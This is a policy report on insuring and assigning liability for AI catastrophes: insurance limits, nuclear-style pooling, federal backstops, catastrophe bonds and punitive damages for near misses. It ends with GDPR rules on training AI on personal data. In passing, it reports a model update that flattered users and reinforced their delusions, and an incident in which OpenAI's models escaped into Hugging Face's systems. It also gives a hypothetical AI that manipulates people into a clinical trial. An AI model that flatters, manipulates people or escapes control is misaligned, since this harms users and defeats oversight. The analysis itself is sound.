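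*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) also reports Anthropic's disclosure that its insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement was five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. Anthropic also disclosed that it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to compensate others for their losses without limit. It would have to pay anything above its policy limits itself.

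Customers must cover many other losses themselves. CSIS reports that frontier developers generally promise to defend business customers against copyright and other intellectual property claims, but cap most of their other liability to a customer at 12 months of fees. Under such a cap, a clinic that pays $20,000 a year for a chatbot and owes an injured patient $2 million can recover at most $20,000 from the developer. The patient, who signed no such contract, could still try to sue the developer directly.

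OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. A captive can pass some of the risk to outside insurers, but the owner bears the rest. Outside insurers therefore have little influence over frontier developers for now. A company that could lose billions is unlikely to change how it trains a model for the sake of $300 million of cover.

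### One failure and a thousand claims

Insurers keep their limits low partly because they fear correlated losses, which hit many customers at once. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a given year, pays out an average of $10 million a year. If the customers use unrelated systems, the total rarely strays far from this average. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about three losses. With $19 million available, the insurer could pay every claim in at least 99.5 per cent of years, as European solvency rules require.

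Now suppose that all 1,000 customers rely on the same model, which has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. If it fails, every customer loses $1 million. The insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. To meet the same standard, it needs $1 billion.

Customers' premiums have to cover the return investors expect for putting up that money. If investors want an average return of 10 per cent on the capital they put at risk, each customer with an unrelated system pays a premium of about $10,800, while each customer of the shared model pays $100,000. Premiums from the shared model's customers bring in $100 million, and investors supply the other $900 million. In an average year, $10 million of those premiums goes on claims and $90 million goes to investors as their return. Few companies would pay $100,000 a year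 to insure against a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million.

Finding more customers would not solve the problem. If all the customers relied on the same model, doubling their number would exactly double the money the insurer needs. The increase would be smaller if they used unrelated systems.

The market lies between the two cases. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80 per cent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. But each company offers several models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a second provider as a backup. A backup helps when a model stops working, but less so when the model keeps running and gives bad answers that nobody notices. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models flatter users and reinforce their delusions, and took a week to withdraw it.

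Some insurers exclude losses that begin with a failure at the company supplying the model. This removes cover for the kind of accident that customers can do least to prevent. The exclusion is also hard to apply, because without detailed logs, nobody may be able to tell whether the model was faulty or the customer had set it up badly.

### Plans for a larger market

Trout and colleagues think that AI agents are becoming harder to insure, even though AI seems to cause fewer incidents per use. By their estimate, incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350 per cent a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80 per cent over the period. They warn that the data are noisy. Meanwhile, agents' abilities have improved faster than their reliability, so the worst incidents have become more serious, from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over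 deaths in 2025.

Fewer accidents can cost more in total if some are much more severe. For example, 100 incidents at $10,000 each cost $1 million, but 20 incidents cost about $10.2 million if one costs $10 million and the rest cost $10,000 each.

Agents also change too quickly for past claims to be a good guide to future ones. The length of the tasks they can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. By the end of a one-year policy, an insurer could be covering agents that handle tasks eight times as long as those they could handle when it set the premium.

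Even so, Trout and colleagues argue that policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Their eight-part plan, which the Centre for the Governance of AI also presents on its website as *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, mainly concerns companies that build on or use frontier models. Insurers would share incident data, study how one failure could spread to many customers, support technical standards, and agree on clear policy wording. They would test a customer's systems before selling cover, and base the premium on the results and on how much the customer uses AI. They would then monitor the customer during the year, investigate the cause of any accident, and use the findings to improve the standards.

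Malpractice insurance for anaesthetists is one precedent cited for using insurance to govern AI. American insurers began pooling confidential claims data after premiums rose in the 1970s, and doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices got discounts of 15 to 25 per cent. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though the insurers' project was probably not the only cause. Anaesthesia also changed slowly enough for old claims to remain useful.

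Insurers usually prefer to keep their claims data private so they can set better prices than their rivals. Trout and colleagues reply that AI data go out of date within months, so keeping them private brings little advantage. Such rapid change also makes a shared database less valuable, so the plan depends heavily on testing current systems. Raising today's highest specialist limit to $1 billion by 2030 would mean a twentyfold increase in about four years, in an industry that does not usually cooperate in this way.

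Gregory Allen, writing for CSIS, proposes a larger role for governments. He would start with a federal incident database. Companies could report ordinary failures anonymously, as pilots report near misses, but would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. He would then bring state and federal officials together to recommend how broad exclusions should be, map the gaps they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's ordered its insurers to make similar declarations about cyber risk from 2019.

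Allen also wants governments to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check whether AI developers meet specified safety outcomes. Insurers could then rely on an expert's inspection instead of a questionnaire. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen answers that the state would license the verifiers, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but verifiers would still want repeat business from the developers they check.

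Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verification idea, paid for the CSIS report and employs someone who co-wrote AIUC's plan, so the two proposals are not entirely independent. Others, including Schwarcz and Wolff, also support collecting incident data.

Allen's remaining proposal is a federal backstop, a government promise to pay losses above what private insurance covers. He would have Congress prepare it now but wait for better data on losses before putting it into effect.

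## Pooling catastrophic losses among developers, insurers and the state

Allen's CSIS proposal for a federal backstop follows the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that determines who pays for American nuclear accidents. Utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell it. Congress responded by requiring reactor owners to carry insurance and capping their liability. Most plans for covering AI catastrophes borrow something from this law.

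### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Owners of American nuclear plants must buy as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million per site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells the policies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million a year, or 0.22 per cent of the policy limit.

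If an accident does more than $500 million of harm to the public, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the excess equally, paying up to about $158 million per reactor, and only after the accident. Together they could raise $15 billion. A 5 per cent surcharge and the private insurance would bring the total to about $16.3 billion.

If an accident did $3 billion of harm, the insurers would pay the first $500 million and the reactor owners would divide the other $2.5 billion, or $26.3 million per reactor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026) limits each owner's payments to about $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims might have to wait until the second year for the last of the money. At that rate, paying the full $158 million would take seven years. Owners must prove every year that they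 could pay, for example with a letter of credit. If an owner fails to pay, the commission can pay on the owner's behalf, claim the money back from the owner's property and suspend the owner's licence.

Reactor owners take on all liability to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences. In exchange, the law caps what they owe at about $16.3 billion. Trout and colleagues describe the government as a third layer above the cap, but its promise is vague. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for further damage, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. The Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011 has cost the public more than $90 billion. For a similar American accident, owners would make a separate round of payments for each of the three reactors involved, which would raise the cap to $47.8 billion and leave victims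 dependent on Congress for the rest.

### What the nuclear record shows about safety

No American reactor accident has cost more than private insurance could pay. The most expensive, at Three Mile Island, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, roughly half the cover then available. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had to leave their homes, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. The scheme therefore has a good record of paying modest claims, but reactor owners have never had to share a loss.

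Trout finds that the insurers also became good judges of nuclear risk. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge to the premiums of plants that do badly. These surcharges correlate with the government's safety reports. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once per 400 years of reactor operation. The leading government study had estimated once per 20,000 years. In 1992, researchers compared both figures with the record of actual accidents and found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

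This is impressive evidence that insurers can estimate an unfamiliar danger, but it does not show that they reduced it. The federal government licensed and inspected the same reactors throughout, and owners already had reason to avoid wrecking an expensive plant. If the surcharges match the government's findings, insurers may mostly be noticing faults that officials would have ordered the owners to fix anyway. Insurers also have a limited stake. Adjusted for inflation, the maximum cover they will sell has not grown substantially since 1957.

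People who have studied the scheme disagree about whether it helped the nuclear industry. Trout and colleagues say it nurtured nuclear power by giving private insurers the confidence to enter the market. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that capped liability combined with strict regulation almost entirely stifled nuclear development. Critics of the cap call it a subsidy because owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents.

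Weil objects more strongly to a cap for AI. He argues that a cap makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes. Regulators also know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for much more powerful AI. In the earlier example, a $1 billion precaution against a $1 trillion accident saves a developer with $50 billion in assets only $250 million on average. If the law capped the developer's liability at $16 billion, the saving would fall to $80 million.

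In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) nevertheless recommended strict but limited liability for AI catastrophes, borne by the developer alone, together with compulsory insurance. In a later article, he grants that a limit could create moral hazard, but suggests that the effect would be small if the limit were high, because developers probably would not take much more care beyond a certain size of loss. That is plausible for a manager who already expects to lose the company. But it also implies that raising a developer's liability from $50 billion to $500 billion would do little for safety, which is a problem for several of the proposals below.

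### Three tiers for AI

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes a three-tier scheme that draws on nuclear, terrorism, crop and flood insurance. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance. An industry-run pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses. The federal government would provide reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, against rare losses too large for either.

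Stetler presents the pool as an alternative to licensing systems in which officials try to predict which models will be dangerous. But someone would still have to set the conditions developers must meet to join. If developers could not operate without joining, those conditions would amount to licensing requirements.

Stetler's industry pool also covers different losses from the nuclear one. Reactor owners share the rare, large losses, so each has some reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. If AI developers shared only routine losses, a catastrophe would pass more quickly to the taxpayer, and developers would have less reason to worry about how the others operate.

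Sharing large losses would be harder for AI developers than for reactor owners because there are so few developers. The owners of 95 reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor, but five developers would have to pay $3 billion each. They would probably have to raise the money at a bad time, since a serious AI accident could reduce the revenue and share price of every company in the industry.

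### The cost of a government promise

A backstop can create moral hazard because insurers and developers expect the state to pay for the worst outcomes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped offering affordable terrorism cover, and Congress set up a federal backstop to bring them back. According to Trout and colleagues, it succeeded, but it was a straight subsidy and there is evidence it created moral hazard. Trout is more critical of compensation funds such as the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. A careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one, so he thinks such a fund is reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

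The state can limit the damage by making private companies bear the first losses, charging for its backstop and attaching conditions. Trout and colleagues report that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit. They suggest that the government could require security measures and disclosure as conditions of an AI backstop, and give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons. No private evaluator could produce those scores. The government would still have to price a risk that nobody knows how to estimate.

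Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions why public money should support private AI risks. Governments help to insure vaccines and nuclear energy partly because the public benefits from them, and Tran doubts that AI always offers a comparable benefit. The best answer is probably that governments would end up paying after a catastrophe anyway, and if they promise support in advance, they can at least charge a fee and set some rules. Trout and colleagues also warn that a disaster with only about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if insurers suddenly withdrew cover from other businesses, as they did in 2001.

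A national scheme would also leave out many victims if the harm crossed borders. Countries with nuclear power have a convention that adds international money to national schemes, but it currently provides only about $57 million for an accident in the United States.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk (2026)* rates a government backstop as the option with the most capacity but the weakest political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced the state and the industry to make a deal. Price-Anderson shows that a disaster is not always necessary, since Congress passed it 22 years before Three Mile Island. But utilities in the 1950s would not build reactors without it. AI developers are already building, so they have less reason to accept conditions in return for a backstop.

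### Compulsory insurance, shallow and deep

Trout contrasts a legal duty to insure that he thinks would fail with one that might work. The first would apply to many developers and to the businesses that use their models. It would cover a wide range of harms, with limits of around $100 million, and let insurers exclude catastrophes. Trout expects insurers to compete for this business, do little to study the risk beforehand and learn about it from claims. The largest developers would meet the requirement through their own captive insurers. Customers would get clearer policies, but developers would have little new reason to be careful.

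His preferred version would apply only to the few frontier developers, and only to named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The policies could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons or failures that spread among large numbers of AI agents. Insurers would need a high financial-strength rating, and a developer could not use its own captive insurer.

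This last rule matters because a captive's losses are its parent's losses, so it has no separate reason to be strict. Trout also worries that if the largest developers could insure themselves, smaller ones would struggle to find insurers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* presents captives more favorably, describing them and insurers that several companies own together as the next plausible step. A developer insuring only itself would not pool losses, but the paper is discussing industries whose members face similar AI risks, such as a group of hospitals that pay their own routine losses and buy reinsurance for the large ones.

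The harder problem is that nobody may be willing to sell $2 billion of cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a policy for a few hundred million dollars would cost 6 to 10 per cent of its limit each year. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, about 27 to 45 times what a nuclear site with one reactor pays per dollar of cover. He doesn't expect insurers to offer policies much above $500 million, so there is no market price for the one he wants developers to buy.

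To solve this, he would have governments first encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they would own together. If they did not, the state would set up a joint underwriting association, which forces insurance companies to share a risk that none of them wants. The association would charge more than the mutual, so the threat of it should push developers towards the mutual.

Trout has good reasons to prefer mutuals. Nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve them. Members pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to object when another member is careless, and they know their own business better than an outside insurer does. Nuclear operators already own a mutual that insures their plants and pays for cleanup after an accident. Frontier developers could lend engineers to a similar body. But the developers who own it might be tempted to be too lenient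 with themselves, which is one reason for the financial rating.

The $2 billion requirement would not make a rich developer more exposed to its own accidents. A $2 billion accident would cost an uninsured developer with $50 billion in assets the full $2 billion, but an insured one only the deductible. The policy reduces what the developer loses in any accident smaller than $52 billion. In a larger accident, the developer loses all its assets with or without the policy, which only gives the victims another $2 billion.

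Any gain in safety therefore has to come from the insurer's pricing and monitoring. Suppose a $5 million safeguard cuts the annual chance of a $2 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Without insurance, the safeguard saves the developer an average of $10 million a year in accident losses, so the developer already has a reason to use it. With insurance at a flat premium, the developer saves nothing. If the insurer offers a $10 million discount for the safeguard, the developer has the same incentive as it had without insurance. The public is better off than without insurance only if the insurer spots a danger the developer missed, or insists on a precaution the developer skipped in its hurry to beat a competitor.

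The same policy could affect a start-up with $200 million in assets much more. The $5 million safeguard would save an uninsured start-up of this size only $1 million a year on average, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. A premium that accurately reflected the risk would raise the saving to $10 million. But Trout aims his requirement at the leading developers, most of which are much richer, so the requirement's value depends mainly on how well the insurer understands their models.

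### Catastrophes that insurers foresaw and missed

Trout looked at how insurers had priced four kinds of catastrophe and found that they did fairly well when they knew a risk existed, even if they were unsure how likely it was. Nuclear cover has been profitable, and so has cyber cover in most years. The faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, but early reports suggest that it did not push premiums up much. Life insurers plan for pandemics and came through COVID-19 without serious trouble.

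Insurers did very badly when they had not anticipated a risk. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover for O'Hare airport in Chicago then rose more than 275-fold. In 2020, insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some had believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

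These cases give some hope for AI, because developers and governments have been warning about AI disasters for years. But before COVID-19, everybody knew that pandemics happened, and business insurers still failed to work out how one would affect them. This suggests that recognising a danger in general terms is not enough. An AI insurer might similarly prepare for a biological attack and then face a loss that began with thousands of agents making the same mistake. Trout would therefore require insurers to search systematically for unfamiliar threats, and points out that governments and markets did not foresee the 2001 attacks either.

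Profits are also weak evidence about very rare events. If American Nuclear Insurers had faced a 1 per cent chance of a ruinous accident each year since 1957, it would still have had about a 50 per cent chance of reaching 2025 without one.

### Making rivals pay the excess

Price-Anderson makes every reactor owner pay the same amount for someone else's accident. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if an AI developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of it, the other developers would also owe the rest, but in proportion to how risky each of them is. He takes the idea from American state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

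This would give rivals a reason to interfere. Suppose the developer that declined the $1 billion precaution has rivals with $500 billion between them, all of which they would lose after a $1 trillion accident. The precaution cuts the chance of that accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, saving the rivals $2.5 billion on average, so they would gain by paying for it themselves. Friedman also expects developers to share safety research more freely, because a rival's mistake could cost them money.

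The rivals would first have to find out that the precaution was missing, which could mean examining an unreleased model that its developer wants to hide from them. They would also have to agree on how to split the cost, and each would prefer the others to pay.

Friedman suggests measuring riskiness with a formula based on computing power, the size of a developer's models and its revenue from AI. These figures are easy to check, but the formula, like premiums based on revenue, would not reward a developer for taking more care. An assessment of safeguards would be a better basis, if anyone could produce one that competing developers trusted.

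A developer might be less careful if others paid for its accidents. Friedman's main answer is that rivals would pay only after the responsible developer had run out of money, so its incentives would stay as they are now. But he hesitates over this rule because bankruptcy might destroy a company that was close to an important safety discovery or hand its technology to a more reckless owner. The law could instead require rivals to start paying before the developer ran out of money, and treat their payments as a loan.

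Even the whole industry could not pay for every catastrophe. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Pooling losses might also bankrupt a careful developer after a competitor's disaster.

Both this scheme and Trout's mutual would require competitors to work together, which could break competition law. Friedman thinks courts would probably accept genuine cooperation on safety, but he would write an exemption into the statute to remove any doubt. The exemption would be difficult to draft because it should not let competitors agree on prices or divide up customers, but some safety measures, such as delaying a dangerous model, also affect competition. If the law required insurance and a mutual was the only seller, its owners could keep out a new rival by refusing to cover it. A duty to accept any developer that met published standards would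 help, provided the existing members did not write the standards to suit themselves.

### Selling the risk to investors

Developers could also raise money from investors outside both AI and insurance. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put up money in advance and lose it if a specified disaster happens. In return, they receive high payments as long as it does not.

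Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover for three years. It sets up a separate company, which sells $100 million of bonds to investors and keeps the money in safe assets. Reti and Weil guess that the expected loss would be 2 per cent a year and that investors would demand annual payments of 10 to 14 per cent. At 12 per cent, the developer pays investors $12 million a year. If there is no disaster, they collect $36 million over three years and get their $100 million back. If a disaster happens just after the second payment, they have collected $24 million and can lose the whole $100 million, which goes towards compensation.

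The developer pays six times the expected loss, but the money is already available when the accident happens, so victims do not depend on an insurer or a rival developer being able to pay.

The market would start small. Reti and Weil imagine five developers each spending about $10 million a year, which would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think cover could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. That would usefully add to private insurance, but it would still be tiny compared with the losses from a $1 trillion accident.

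Reti and Weil also want the bonds to reward safety. Independent assessors would score each developer, and safer developers would pay investors less. On $100 million of bonds, paying 10 rather than 14 per cent would save a developer $4 million a year. But Reti and Weil say that frontier developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, so this saving is unlikely to change much. The audits and public disclosure that investors would demand might matter more.

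The bond also needs a rule for when investors lose their money. Paying only after a court awards damages should be fairly accurate but could take years. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be faster but might miss the disaster that actually happens. The bond could also pay when AI losses across the whole industry passed a threshold, but then a careful developer could end up sharing the cost of a careless one. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, nobody has yet found a suitable measure for AI.

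Catastrophe bonds for hurricanes appeal to investors partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster would probably hit AI catastrophe bonds and technology shares at the same time. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares. They add that failure to sell the bonds at a plausible price would be informative, because it might mean that the danger was greater than developers had assumed. It might also mean that investors did not trust the rule for paying out.

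### Charging for near misses

All these arrangements pay out after a disaster. Weil's plan for punitive damages would instead make developers pay for the risk of a disaster when a smaller harm occurs. In his example, a drug company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company would compensate the patients as usual. If the case showed that whoever trained or deployed the system had risked a far greater catastrophe, a court would make them pay for that risk too. The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 might also raise the question of whether a developer had risked a far greater catastrophe.

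The plan works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If a catastrophe killed a million people and courts valued each life at $10 million, the harm would total $10 trillion. If a developer and its insurers could pay at most $20 billion per case, it would take 500 near misses for every catastrophe for the damages to equal that harm. With only 10, the damages would total $200 billion, or 2 per cent of the harm. Weil accepts this limit and calls for research into how courts could estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen.

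Such large penalties would also give developers a strong reason to hide the near misses that insurers and governments are trying to collect data on. And they would make liability harder to insure. Trout and colleagues report that scholars disagree about whether the law should expand punitive damages, as Weil wants, or restrict them so that insurers can predict their losses better.

Human extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit or receive compensation, and a smaller catastrophe could still destroy the courts. A larger mutual or a more generous backstop would not help. Weil's approach has one advantage for these outcomes, which is that punitive damages could influence developers beforehand, but only if there were enough warnings. If warnings turned out to be rare, Weil would consider making developers get approval before release, as drug companies do in the United States.

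## Consent and the personal data used to train AI

Consent gives people a say when a company wants to use their data, whereas insurance and compensation schemes pay them after an AI system has harmed them. In the European Union, the main law on this is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identifiable person, even if that person has made it public. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using such information, and a developer needs only one. AI developers often rely on legitimate interest, which lets them use personal data without asking the person, provided that the use is necessary and the person's interests do not outweigh the developer's.

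### What valid consent requires

Suppose Ana, who lives in Lisbon, wrote a public Facebook post in 2015 saying that she was starting work at a bakery on Monday and thanking her friend Rui for recommending her. A developer now wants to train a model on the post. Under the GDPR, valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Ana would have to know which company was asking and what it planned to do, and then agree by a clear action, such as ticking a box. Silence or a pre-ticked box would not count. Her consent would probably not be freely given if refusing meant losing her account. The developer must be able to prove that she consented, and she must be able to withdraw her consent as easily as she gave it.

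Meta, which owns Facebook, could at least message Ana. A developer that copied the post from the open web probably has no address for her and may not know which of many Anas wrote it. It would also struggle to tell her specifically what she was consenting to, because people may use a general-purpose model for almost anything. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a summary of a German journal article by Daniel Sens and Hendrik Sievers, adds that consent is legally fragile even after a company obtains it, since the person can withdraw it.

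Ana cannot consent for Rui, who is also in the post. If three in ten people would let a developer use their data, and each decided independently, all four people named in a post would agree less than 1 per cent of the time (0.3⁴). Friends often think alike, so the real figure would be higher, but it could not exceed 30 per cent.

A few developers have tried to avoid the problem by using less of the web. Lokke Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg University, describes one example, the Dutch language model GPT-NL, in an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. GPT-NL is trained only on collections whose owners have opted in, such as government documents, archives and newspapers. Because a publisher's permission doesn't cover the people in its articles, GPT-NL keeps information only about people with a Wikipedia page, and only about their public role. GPT-NL shows that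 a model can be built without scraping, but a frontier developer that took this approach would have to give up most of the text it now uses.

### The legitimate interest test

A developer that relies on legitimate interest has to pass a three-step test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, restated this requirement in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026). They insist that a company carry out the test case by case.

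The developer must first identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot that answers questions in Portuguese would qualify, even if the motive is commercial, but collecting Ana's post because it might be useful some day would not.

The next step is necessity, which means the developer should not use Ana's personal data if it could build an equally good chatbot without it. It could, for instance, remove her name and Rui's, or train only on novels and public records. The developer will reply that a model cannot learn from novels how people chat about new jobs, and that nobody can perfectly anonymise billions of posts. This is a fair reason to use the wording of the post but a weaker reason to keep the names, because the model can learn how people thank a friend without learning who Rui is.

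Finally, the developer must weigh its interest against those of Ana and Rui. The post is public and harmless, which counts in the developer's favour. But Ana wrote it in 2015 for people she knew, and could hardly have expected a company to train a chatbot on it. Moerel argues that making something publicly accessible does not put it in the public domain, because people share information in a particular context, and others sometimes publish it to violate someone's privacy. The developer can shift the balance by removing names before training, blocking answers about private individuals and letting Ana opt out in advance, all of which reduce the risk to her.

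Much therefore depends on how a regulator or court judges expectations and safeguards, and two careful lawyers could disagree about the same post.

### The right to object and sensitive data

When a company relies on legitimate interest, the people whose data it uses can object under Article 21 of the GDPR. They have to give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company can carry on if it has compelling reasons that override theirs. Direct marketing is the only use for which an objection always succeeds.

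This right works best against a company that knows its users. Meta can show Ana a form and match her answer to her account, but she may never hear of a developer that scraped her post, so she will not know to object. Moerel points out that an effective opt-out from scraping would need a worldwide register of everybody who had refused, which she considers impossible and undesirable. People who forgot to sign up, such as the 80-year-old grandmother in her example, would lose protection. Moerel would prefer rules that protect people whether or not they fill in a form, such as requiring developers to remove names as soon as they collect the data. She also works for a commercial law firm, but these rules would put more duties on developers than a form does.

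The GDPR sets stricter rules for special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. If Ana's post had said that she was going back to work after chemotherapy, the developer would need one of a short list of exceptions as well as a legitimate interest. One exception is explicit consent. Another is for facts that a person has "manifestly made public" about herself, which might cover Ana's own post but not one in which Rui mentioned her illness.

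A scraper cannot avoid collecting some posts like Rui's. In 2023, in a case about Meta's advertising, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the prohibition covers a whole batch of data if the batch contains even one sensitive item and the company collected the items together without separating them. On a strict reading of the ruling, almost any large scrape of the web breaks the prohibition.

### What regulators and courts decided about Meta

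The same 2023 judgment made it hard for Meta to rely on legitimate interest for personalised advertising. The court reasoned that users could not reasonably expect a social network to use their data this way without their consent, even though the service was free. Privacy groups argued that users had no more reason to expect their old posts to be used to train AI, but regulators and courts have been more lenient about training.

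The Irish Data Protection Commission supervises Meta because the company has its European headquarters in Ireland. The commission discussed AI training with technology companies for two years and asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion, which the board gave in December 2024. According to Moerel, Meta then changed its plan to train on public posts by adults. It gave users longer notice and a simpler objection form, which had to stay available for more than a year. It also agreed to remove identifying details, filter the training data and the model's outputs, and document its legal assessments. On 21 May 2025 the commission announced that it would monitor how Meta carried out these changes, and it did not stop the training.

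Two days later, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an injunction. Applying the three steps, the court found that Meta had a legitimate purpose, that no less intrusive method would work as well, and that Meta's interest outweighed that of its users. It gave weight to the fact that search engines could already find the posts and that users could object or make their posts private. It also held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data did not protect someone mentioned in another person's post until she asked Meta to remove the information. This interpretation avoids making large-scale training illegal, but to be protected, people must request the removal of information from posts they may never have seen.

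Hamburg's data protection authority had objected to the Cologne decision and begun an urgent procedure to override the Irish regulator. It dropped the case for the sake of a consistent European approach, without ruling on whether its objections were right. A second German court, in Schleswig-Holstein, also left the matter unsettled in August 2025, when it rejected another application against Meta because the applicant had waited too long for the case to count as urgent.

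Other regulators have mostly followed Ireland. In September 2025 the United Kingdom's regulator let LinkedIn train on its users' data with similar safeguards. The Dutch authority expressed serious concerns about LinkedIn's plans but, according to Moerel, did not follow up. Regulators' positions have changed markedly since 2019, when the British and Hamburg regulators held that a company needed users to opt in before it reused the data its service had generated.

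Both decisions are narrow. The Cologne court ruled on an application for interim relief after a summary examination of the law, and the court and the Irish regulator were both considering public posts by adults who had accounts and could be notified. A developer with no relationship to Ana could not offer the same safeguards, and Meta would have a much weaker case for training on her private messages.

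### The proposed Article 88c

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The article would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems "where appropriate". They would have to minimise the data, be more transparent and give people an unconditional right to object, without having to give a reason. A second provision would create an exception for sensitive data that remain in a dataset by accident. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data and delete any they found. If deletion took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the model's answers instead.

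The EDPB and EDPS replied in February 2026 that Article 88c was unnecessary. The EDPB had already accepted in 2024 that legitimate interest could justify AI training in some cases, so a provision saying that it "may" do so adds nothing. If legislators wanted the article anyway, the two bodies asked them to state that all three steps of the legitimate-interest test still applied, to define "operation", and to require developers to tell people about the right to object before training started. They wanted people told before training because personal data can be hard to remove from a model afterwards.

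They were more positive about the exception for sensitive data because they accepted that a developer cannot always avoid collecting some. But they wanted it to exclude what people type into a chatbot, and to require developers to document their efforts to delete the data. Moerel thinks the exception misses an obvious problem, which is that a useful model should know some sensitive data, such as the Pope's religion. Developers don't leave that in by accident, and none would want to filter it out.

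Supporters think the article would remove a deterrent to building AI in Europe. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think tank report that Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla supported, calls it a genuine gain. The report makes some of the same complaints as regulators about the drafting, including the words "where appropriate", and warns that national governments could bring back a consent requirement. Some business groups wanted the whole package to go further. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, Sweden's main business federation objected that the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, was retreating from simplification.

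Privacy groups see the article as a blanket permission. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems calls it "digital expropriation". The group argues that it would let companies use chats and posts from decades ago, including those of people who were never their customers, and would mainly benefit the American companies that already hold the most data. CERRE also concludes that parts of the package could strengthen the largest companies, because small developers find it harder to pay for repeated legal assessments.

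The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and renumbered the article 88 bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that companies would not need consent but would still have to weigh the interests involved, because the legal ground the article refers to requires it. If so, noyb goes too far in describing AI processing as automatically lawful. Its fear is still reasonable, because a court that found the interests evenly balanced might read the new article as a sign that legislators favoured the developer.

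The Council's text also replaces the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed with the ordinary right in Article 21, which it applies to all AI processing, whatever the legal ground. Ana could therefore find it harder to object under the Council's version if she simply disliked the idea of training a chatbot. For sensitive data, the Council would allow only what a developer collected incidentally, and would require the developer to delete any it found if that was technically possible.

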